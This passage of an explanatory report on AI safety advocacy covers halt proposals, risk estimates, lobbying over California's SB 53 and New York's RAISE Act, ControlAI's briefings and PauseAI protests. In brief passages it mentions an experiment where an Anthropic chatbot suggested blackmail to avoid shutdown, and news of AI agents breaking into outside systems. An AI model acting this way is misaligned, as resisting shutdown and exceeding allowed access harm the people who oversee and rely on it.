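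Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI that may be untrustworthy, once thought the problem needed deep new insights. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would probably solve much of it, but has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or desire to carry out.

A law can require the measures, and auditors can check them, if Shlegeris is right. But if Soares is right, nobody can write an adequate list of measures, and a company could pass every audit and still build something lethal. More discussion may not resolve the disagreement. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* had taken people through the pessimistic argument piece by piece and reported that they still sincerely rejected a few pieces. They disputed, for example, how readily an AI would accept correction and how suddenly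 its abilities might jump.

### Can a halt be won and enforced?

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a proposal called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team recommends Plan A but puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

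Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* how two countries that distrust each other could enforce the deal. Because few companies make advanced AI chips, inspectors at the factories could ensure that new chips went only to data centres that both sides could monitor. They could find existing chips by checking customer records and looking for data centres, which are very large. The team thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

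Alexander thinks a very long halt would fail. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might become dangerous after a little more than a decade. Better algorithms would eventually let small, easily hidden computers do what now takes a giant data centre. The world would also still face the risk of nuclear war and pandemics, which safe AI might help prevent. Alexander therefore wants to use the delay to solve alignment within a decade or two.

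Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the 2025 statement partly because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence or of what counts as working on it. Barak also expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy, which would be terrible for safety. The objection about secrecy applies much less to a deal with inspections, and Barak later praised Plan A's emphasis on openness but disagreed with other parts of it.

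Others want to go further than Plan A. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of MIRI, compared four possible futures and preferred one in which governments build an "off switch" for frontier AI and then halt development. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* interprets their report as showing that this route depends on the fewest conditions. But one of those conditions is presumably cooperation between rival powers, which is so hard to achieve that the plan could still be unlikely to succeed. Soares also favours a shutdown but would not oppose trying Plan A, since it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop. Kokotajlo's team thinks a full shutdown would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

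Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If that is right, a national law can do some good even before there is a treaty.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, has estimated how much a stronger political effort would reduce the risk of AI taking over. In his Plan D scenario, which is close to the present situation, companies race and perhaps ten people inside each try to get safety measures adopted. Greenblatt put the risk at about 45% in that scenario and about 7% in Plan A, which has a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown.

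These estimates are one forecaster's tentative judgements about situations that nobody has observed. Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025, but forecasting a year of progress well is weak evidence of accuracy about takeover. The estimates also depend on alignment getting easier with time and effort. Political will reduces risk partly because governments can require known safety measures and partly because a slowdown gives researchers time to find and apply new ones. The extra time helps less if Soares is right about alignment. If Lee is right about superintelligence, 45% was far too high to begin with.

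Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A estimate from 7% to about 19%, because the lower figure would require a nearly ideal version of the plan. This cuts the plan's estimated benefit from 38 percentage points to 26. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

The 26-point reduction in risk would come from securing the whole agreement, which no single campaign can expect to do. A campaign that raised the chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A by one percentage point would reduce the overall risk by 0.01 × 26, or 0.26 points. That would still be a large effect for a small organisation, if the estimates are even roughly right.

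### Does a modest law lead to a stronger one?

Greenblatt thinks even a poorly implemented version of Plan A would help and could develop into a better one. Kokotajlo supports taking several smaller steps now, including chip tracking, whistleblower protection and a cap on the share of computing power that companies use for research. These steps would give a government some of the information and staff it needs to enforce a stricter law.

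*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* draws the opposite lesson from the veto of California's SB 1047. It concludes that asking for less gains advocates nothing, and that they should campaign until a pause becomes a serious option. The bill applied only to very large or costly models and required safety plans, yearly audits and whistleblower protection, but frontier companies still fought it. Other critics of modest laws worry more about what happens if one passes, because legislators may then decide that they have dealt with AI.

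Later events offer some support to each side. California enacted the milder SB 53 a year after the veto, so asking for less eventually produced a law. Encode later pushed for audits in Illinois, which is how a first law is meant to lead to a stronger one. But the FRONTIER Act would now override both states' rules on frontier developers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose a modest law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, a strong law would cut it by 10, and a group that holds out for the strong law has a 10% chance of getting it. The expected benefit of holding out is then 0.10 × 10 = 1 percentage point.

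A group that seeks the modest law has a 0.6 chance of getting it passed. If it fails, there is a 0.08 chance of a strong law later. If it succeeds, there is a 0.15 chance that legislators later turn the modest law into the strong one.

| What happens | Chance | Risk cut (points) | Expected benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest law passes and becomes the strong law | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 | 10 | 0.90 |
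| Modest law passes and stays modest | 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Modest law fails, but a strong law passes later | 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Total | | | 1.73 |

Seeking the modest law has the higher expected benefit, at 1.73 compared with 1.00 for holding out. If legislators would never strengthen that law, the expected benefit of seeking it falls to (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.08 × 10) = 0.92, and holding out is slightly better. Two groups could therefore agree on every other number and still take opposite sides on the same bill, because one expects legislators to strengthen the law later and the other expects them to leave it unchanged.

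With these numbers, the modest law is the better choice if the chance of strengthening it later is above about 1.5%. If holding out had a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, that threshold would rise to 20%. The example also assumes that a strong law is equally valuable whenever it passes, which someone who expects superintelligence within three years shouldn't accept.

### Should advocates work with AI companies?

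Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that safety researchers inside frontier companies have won substantial computing power for alignment research. Outsiders could hardly have done that. Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that there may be good reasons for safety researchers and the people who build AI to belong to the same community.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry or let it "set the narrative". Some critics fear "safetywashing", in which a company uses safety work to improve its reputation while building more powerful models just as fast. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* compares AI safety researchers to environmentalists who try to make fossil fuels cleaner. It says the researchers share the AI industry's belief that its product is the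 way to a good future, and often join AI companies or found new ones. The post calls for more people who care about progress but refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable.

The comparison with fossil fuel companies is only partly fair. Exxon, De Simone's example, knowingly lied about the effects of its products, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement that AI might cause extinction. They still have a conflict of interest, though. Anthropic has called for regulation for years, but its leaked bill was weaker than the one already before Congress. Advocacy groups can use a company's technical knowledge and still check the company's proposals against what outside critics say.

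### Questions to answer before comparing groups

Rough answers are enough, and it helps to write them down before reading any group's own arguments.

1. Which harm matters most: misuse, loss of control or concentration of power?
2. If policy stays as it is, how likely is that harm, and by what year?
3. If every company applied all the safety measures known today, how much of the risk would remain?
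4. Could the United States and China keep an agreement to slow down for ten years, and would a slowdown in one country be worth having without it?
5. If a modest law passed next year, how likely is a much stronger one before the year given in the second answer?
6. What could a safety team inside an AI company change that outside pressure could not?
7. Which of these answers, if it turned out to be wrong, would change the policy that seems best?

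## How do groups persuade lawmakers, and how well does it work?

Most groups that want a law rely on insider work. They find a legislator willing to introduce a proposal, then try to keep its main clauses in the bill until it becomes law. In the best-documented American example, California's SB 53, the sponsors needed two attempts and gave up several demands. In Britain, ControlAI instead started by asking lawmakers one at a time to sign a public statement.

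### What a staff member does at each step

The staff member first works out who can stop the proposal. A California bill has to get past committee chairs, both chambers and the governor. In Britain the government controls most of the House of Commons' time, so one minister can matter more than a hundred backbenchers (MPs without a government or party post). The staff member then lists these people and finds out who each one listens to, such as an aide, a trusted colleague, a union or a large local employer.

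The staff member also has to judge what each legislator can support without too much political risk. A legislator may agree with a bill in private but fear angering party leaders or being blamed for lost jobs. A narrower bill reduces that risk, and evidence of public support can too. ControlAI shows British lawmakers a poll it ran with YouGov, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

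*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how ControlAI briefs lawmakers. Two ControlAI staff members usually attend, and a briefing lasts about 45 minutes. They assume very little knowledge, since 80–85% of the British lawmakers they met were only somewhat familiar with AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, who are mostly busy with constituents' problems. The briefers start with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and show who signed it, because lawmakers give more weight to a Nobel laureate's word than to a campaigner's.

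Lawmakers are usually polite, so praise after a meeting means little. García Martínez looks for actions, such as the lawmaker introducing a colleague or offering to host an event in Parliament. Meetings with aides are a good place to test new arguments, since aides ask more questions and give franker answers. Much of the remaining work is sending reminders.

A briefing also needs to end with a request. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes a parliamentarian who interrupted halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A staff member might suggest a question for the lawmaker to ask a minister, or hand over a draft amendment.

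Few legislators have anyone free to write a technical bill, so an advocacy group's lawyers often write the first draft. The group then needs a legislator to introduce it, preferably someone on the relevant committee or with allies in other parties. After that, its staff testify at hearings, answer questions from committee aides and collect letters of support.

Coalition partners help advocates persuade legislators who care little about AI catastrophe. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, more than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Governor Newsom in support of SB 53, arguing that children would be safer if similar rules had existed when social media began. Encode was one of the main organisers. Partners often have their own aims. Economic Security California Action, which sponsored SB 53 with Encode and the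 Secure AI Project, also wanted wider access to computing power, and the bill included plans for a public computing cluster.

As a bill moves, staff compare each new version with the last and warn partners about changes. They need to know before the final negotiation which clauses the group will give up. García Martínez compares this to getting planning permission for a building, where you protect the parts that hold it up and don't lose the permit over a windowsill. Coalition members may disagree about which clauses are essential.

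### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode, according to his office.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to have safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state attorney general could sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic won some amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

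Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom also sought advice from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Its final report, in June 2025, favoured more disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent checks on companies' claims. This gave the advocates an opportunity, since Newsom would find it awkward to veto recommendations from experts he had chosen.

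### How SB 53 became law

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a smaller measure on whistleblowers and public computing. In July he expanded it with provisions that drew on the experts' report, as Encode AI (2025) announced. The new version required large developers to publish and follow safety policies. It also brought back outside audits, but only from 2030.

Further amendments removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue would have to disclose much less. The technology industry had asked for this change, according to Politico reporting cited in Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*.

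A September analysis by the California State Assembly lists the last round of concessions. Companies would confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal models, instead of publishing assessments. Some kinds of incident would count only if they caused harm. Cities and counties could no longer pass their own rules for frontier developers.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 during summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
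|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | From 2030, then removed | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Highest fine | A share of the model's computing cost | $10 million | $1 million |

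The Assembly passed the final version of SB 53 by 57–7 and the Senate by 29–8. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office presented the law as good for innovation as well as safety in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

It's hard to tell which concession won the governor's signature, or whether all of them were needed. The bill also had more industry support than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta called it a positive step. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. The same outlet's *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that, two months after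 the vote, Wiener indicated he could not recall key details of the last changes to the whistleblower clause.

The audits were probably the most serious loss. Without them, the state depends mainly on companies and their employees to reveal whether a company is following its own safety plan. Newsom might have accepted a bill that included audits, since his experts had favoured independent checks, but the sponsors would have risked losing the whole bill by keeping them in.

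A $1 million fine is also small for a developer above the $500 million revenue threshold, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. So the law's effect will depend more on publicity, repeated violations and whether other states build on it than on the size of a single fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. That version barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

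New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this one on those terms in December 2025, and the agreed changes brought the law much closer to SB 53. They removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law still goes further than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services oversees them.

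In both states, the legislature had already passed a stronger bill than the governor would accept. The industry can therefore concentrate on the governor's office, while an advocate who wins over legislators but leaves the governor's advisers until the end may have little left to bargain with.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching British lawmakers in late 2024. In the statement it wants lawmakers to sign, ControlAI notes that leading scientists and company heads have warned of extinction, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Aides and MPs told ControlAI's staff that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

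By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 members of the UK and devolved parliaments, and about one in three had signed. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters started introducing colleagues, and lawmakers could see that people they trusted had already signed.

The total passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 on 5 May 2026, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. By then the staff had held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the lawmakers they met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards.

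The campaign grew faster in 2025 but then slowed. It gained roughly 11 supporters a month between May and December 2025, and about five a month from then until May 2026. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in late July. ControlAI may have run out of easily persuaded lawmakers, or its staff may have turned to other work, including legislation.

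More than 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. The group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States.

The British campaign has also led to parliamentary action. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support (transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. In a later article for PoliticsHome, Sobel urged the Lords to take up the idea.

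On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development and use of superintelligence in the UK, restrict work that leads towards it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around human authorities. The Sanders–Casar definition is broader, as it would cover systems that match people across many tasks even if they posed no such threat.

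The government refused to support Sobel's bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support. Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the bill would next be debated on 13 November.

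On 19 November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Eleven days later Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and called on countries to unite behind that principle. His wording is close to the campaign's, but he spoke after months of news about AI agents breaking into outside systems, and those incidents could have prompted his remarks without any campaign.

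### What is a signature worth?

A signature shows that a lawmaker is willing to be publicly associated with a concern, but it doesn't commit them to a vote. It gives advocates a reason to go back with a larger request, and may reassure other lawmakers who are afraid to go first.

ControlAI's statement asks for much less than the group wants. It calls for binding regulation, which the government had already promised, and doesn't mention a ban, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing party policy. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer prominent in the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. Some supporters of a ban would worry that such investment adds to the race.

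Later requests are a better guide to how far supporters will go. Eleven MPs co-sponsored Sobel's amendment in March, when roughly 46 MPs had signed or would soon sign the statement. The September letter, which called for an outright ban, drew more support. Its 70-odd signatories equalled about three-quarters of the statement's Westminster total in May, although the two lists may not contain the same people. Neither request required supporters to vote against their party leaders, which would be a harder test.

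lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds its recruitment among the fastest, with only about three staff working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate group, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The authors belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They also chose the comparison groups themselves, and mostly measure how quickly a group collected names.

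Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign is a more useful comparison for a group that wants a law. It began in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and persuaded 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, to sign a motion for a climate bill. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI has the support of about 7% of MPs. Signing a motion takes less courage than signing a statement about extinction, but ministers find it hard to ignore support from most of the Commons.

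The AI industry also has much better access to ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The gap is partly because ControlAI chooses to focus on backbenchers. But ministers decide which bills get government support, so the campaign will eventually have to persuade them or make refusal politically damaging.

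### What research on lobbying adds

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, 2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington between 1999 and 2002. The researchers found the issues by asking a sample of lobbyists what they had recently worked on, so the list wasn't limited to famous disputes. Policy stayed the same on about 60% of the issues, but when it changed, the change was often large. Differences in groups' resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side.

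Defenders of the status quo probably have an advantage in AI policy too. This makes it harder for advocates to get Congress to require audits, and newcomers can expect most such campaigns to fail for years at a time. But the advantage helped those advocates in 2025, when they only had to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws, and it would help opponents of such a block now.

The finding about resources is less reassuring. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count García Martínez quotes, and safety groups have far fewer. If companies all oppose a bill, money may be more one-sided than it was on most of the 98 issues. But companies don't always agree, and SB 53 shows how much an advocate can gain when one or two of them depart from the others' position. The study also covers only issues that already had lobbyists, so it provides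 little evidence about how a new concern gets onto the agenda.

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better meetings. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom were donors. The researchers randomly varied whether the request described them as donors or as local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told the members were donors.

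This result probably applies to AI groups in Washington, since the offices and incentives are similar. A small nonprofit without donors will probably meet mostly junior aides. ControlAI's American figures fit that pattern. By spring 2026 it had briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members of Congress. The experiment measured access and didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes. It is weaker evidence about Britain, where election campaigns cost far less and ControlAI met most of its lawmakers in person.

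Groups without money can ask voters to contact lawmakers instead. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. Being chosen raised a legislator's chance of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points.

That is a large effect for a cheap tactic, but the bill was easy to like and no trillion-dollar industry opposed it. The closest match in AI policy would be a bill in a state legislature whose members hear little from voters about AI. In a chamber of 80 members, such as California's Assembly, 12 points would be nearly ten votes, which could rescue a close bill. It would not have changed the outcome for SB 53, which passed the Assembly with 16 votes more than it needed and then depended on the governor's decision.

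Emails may also work less well than calls. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza estimates that these directly produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Emails cost the group very little, and they may have made other lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting. But meetings have so far been a far more productive way to win signatures than emails.

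## What do public campaigns and protests achieve?

A briefing can convince a legislator that superintelligence is dangerous, but the legislator may still do nothing if no voter has asked for action. Groups that use outsider tactics try to get voters to ask. They have won a lot of attention for little money, though there is little evidence yet that they have changed a law. Research on other movements suggests that large peaceful protests can move politicians. Disruptive protests usually lower support for the people taking part, but they may help more moderate groups in the same movement.

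### Why a persuaded legislator may need voters

In mid-2026, Da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, set out the group's version of this argument in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe an imaginary member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing, believes it and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, over a subject her constituents never mention. If those constituents had been writing to her for six months, the same briefing might have moved her to act. PauseAI says it met a real case in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

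Many voters worry about AI without telling any politician. An Australian volunteer recalled an MP's aide saying at their first meeting that no constituent had ever raised the subject. Yet surveys found that about four in five people were concerned about AI's negative effects.

PauseAI follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. It doesn't expect its supporters' letters to be persuasive in themselves, but even a clumsy letter shows a politician that one voter cares enough to write and may remember the subject at the next election.

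The group also uses a scheme from the American activist Bill Moyer, who thought a movement needs people in four roles to last and tends to stall if one role is missing or dominates the others.

| Role | What people in it do | Who fills it in AI safety, according to PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Make concern seem normal and reasonable | Science communicators, and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio |
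| Change agent | Organise concerned people and win over the majority | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Brief politicians and draft policy | ControlAI and MIRI |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

PauseAI holds protests, so many people would call it a rebel. It says it protests to show how many people care, and keeps its events legal and moderate in tone.

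Moyer's scheme comes from experience of organising, and PauseAI treats it as a rule of thumb. In practice, people in different roles sometimes get in each other's way. Transformer reported that a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and insulted the speaker and the audience. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes' post, one advocate accused Holly Elmore of PauseAI US of repeatedly making personal attacks on people in allied groups, and said this made it hard to work with the organisation. One of Elmore's staff replied that Elmore confronts people who join AI companies because she thinks joining them is morally wrong.

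### PauseAI's record

PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since it began in 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year. It has groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people apply to volunteer each month. The French chapter has over 100 paying members and its own staff. German volunteers have briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed their statement asking the government to support limits that AI developers must never cross.

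PauseAI grows by training organisers who then train others. About 80 people from 15 countries attended a conference it ran in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter. PauseAI bases this approach partly on Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly because they had friends involved and had organised before. If AI activism works the same way, a local group whose members become friends will get them to do more than an advertisement could.

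PauseAI's best-known event is a London march in February 2026, when 300 people walked from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI calls it the largest AI safety protest to date. Only a handful of people came to the group's first protest in May 2023. The BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the march, and newspapers later used pictures of its placards to illustrate articles about public worry over AI. The march got a lot of publicity for its size, but a minister could easily ignore a protest that small, and British climate groups have brought tens of thousands of people to Parliament.

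It's also unclear what the marchers wanted. Some had come because of present-day harms, and PauseAI says they came to support a pause on their own during a discussion afterwards. Someone who was there disputed this, saying that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand, that people at each table only listed their worries, and that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction.

Also in February, eight MEPs attended a conference that PauseAI arranged at the European Parliament. PauseAI says the event led Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest an addition to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that would restrict development once models passed certain levels of capability. This suggestion is the closest thing to a policy result in PauseAI's account. In another campaign, 12 chapters generated thousands of emails to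 representatives in 14 countries, but PauseAI reports no resulting votes or policy changes.

### Four objections, and what critics answered

PauseAI lists four objections to its work: that public opinion has little influence on AI policy, that a movement can't grow fast enough, that it would drift into general hostility to AI, and that a pause is impossible.

PauseAI argues that organised voters change what politicians can do without losing support. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed out that the US government had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 without any visible public campaign for it. Fournes conceded that governments can act without public pressure, but argued that a later government can undo such an order just as quickly. On this narrower view, a movement matters most for laws and treaties that have to last and much less for emergency decisions.

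PauseAI responds to concerns about speed by pointing to its own record. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the funding would produce a large and effective movement in under two years, though in mid-2026 the group had funds only until October. The CeSIA commenter, who supports PauseAI, noted that the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether people avoid the group's name. Fournes answered that the institute spent $17 million in 2024 and that some experts, including Bengio, keep their distance from campaigners to stay neutral.

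Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly. But as Transformer noted, the campaign took 20 years to get from its first committee to a ban on the slave trade. That would be far too slow for anyone who expects AI companies to automate their research by 2028.

The third objection has the most support from PauseAI's own members. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. The writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that simplistic ideas would come to dominate any mass movement, and that the public would associate reasonable safety groups with "perceived crackpot protesters". Another commenter relayed a worry that companies would take over the movement's demands and obtain rules that protect their own position.

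PauseAI tries to prevent this with rules and a single demand. Every chapter accepts a charter and a code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. A precise demand should also make it easier to spot when a company offers something that only looks like a pause. Members could still care more about jobs or copyright, but these measures limit what chapters can ask for in PauseAI's name. The CeSIA commenter also thought a public movement about AI would appear whatever PauseAI did. Local campaigns against data centres suggest that, without PauseAI, such a movement might ignore catastrophic risk.

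PauseAI says that believing the AI race can't be stopped helps keep it going, and that organised voters would be useful for any serious safety law even if a pause never happens. Critics replied that the group works mainly in countries that don't build frontier AI. One critic guessed that American campaigning was three times as likely as Australian campaigning to lead to a treaty, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Volunteers answered that countries outside the US–China rivalry could propose a deal that neither side would see as surrender. PauseAI US does work in the most important country, but it had only three employees in mid-2026.

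### Videos and a bestseller

Advocates can reach far more people online than in the street. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley trained creators who had previously covered subjects such as romance novels and climate change.

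Advocates who pay for an audience give up some control of the message. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is "silly". Creators also need clicks. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a reference to a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Such a title attracts viewers, but an aide who checks the paper may trust the next warning less.

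MIRI's campaign centred on a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published in September 2025. It became a New York Times bestseller and was endorsed by people well outside the field, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. The book's website asked readers to pledge to march on Washington if 100,000 people signed up. By about mid-2026, just over 1,000 had done so.

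That gap is probably typical, since watching or reading takes much less commitment than travelling to a protest. Even a large number of views can have little political effect. If one in every 1,000 viewers of the video with 1.6 million views emailed their MP, that would produce 1,600 emails, enough for about one lawmaker's signature at the rate ControlAI's emails have achieved in Britain. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the true one could be much higher. But a group that reports only views leaves out what matters most, which is how many viewers took action and how lawmakers responded.

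Videos might also help indirectly, by making voters more concerned. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present-day harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants still cared more about the immediate harms. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, also found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.

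The experiment should reassure advocates who fear that talk of extinction distracts from other problems. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought soon after reading a few headlines. It is much harder to get voters to still care months later and tell a politician so. PauseAI expects this to depend on friends and local groups, because people rarely take an embarrassing public position until several people they trust have done so.

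### Stop AI's blockades and the trial

Stop AI thinks ordinary protest is too easy to ignore. Most of its members belonged to a small group who had once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. Police have arrested several members since 2024 for blocking AI companies' offices and other protests.

On 22 February 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting a few feet away on the public pavement, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

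The group hoped that the trial would make a jury of ordinary people consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. In November 2025 a member of its defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness.

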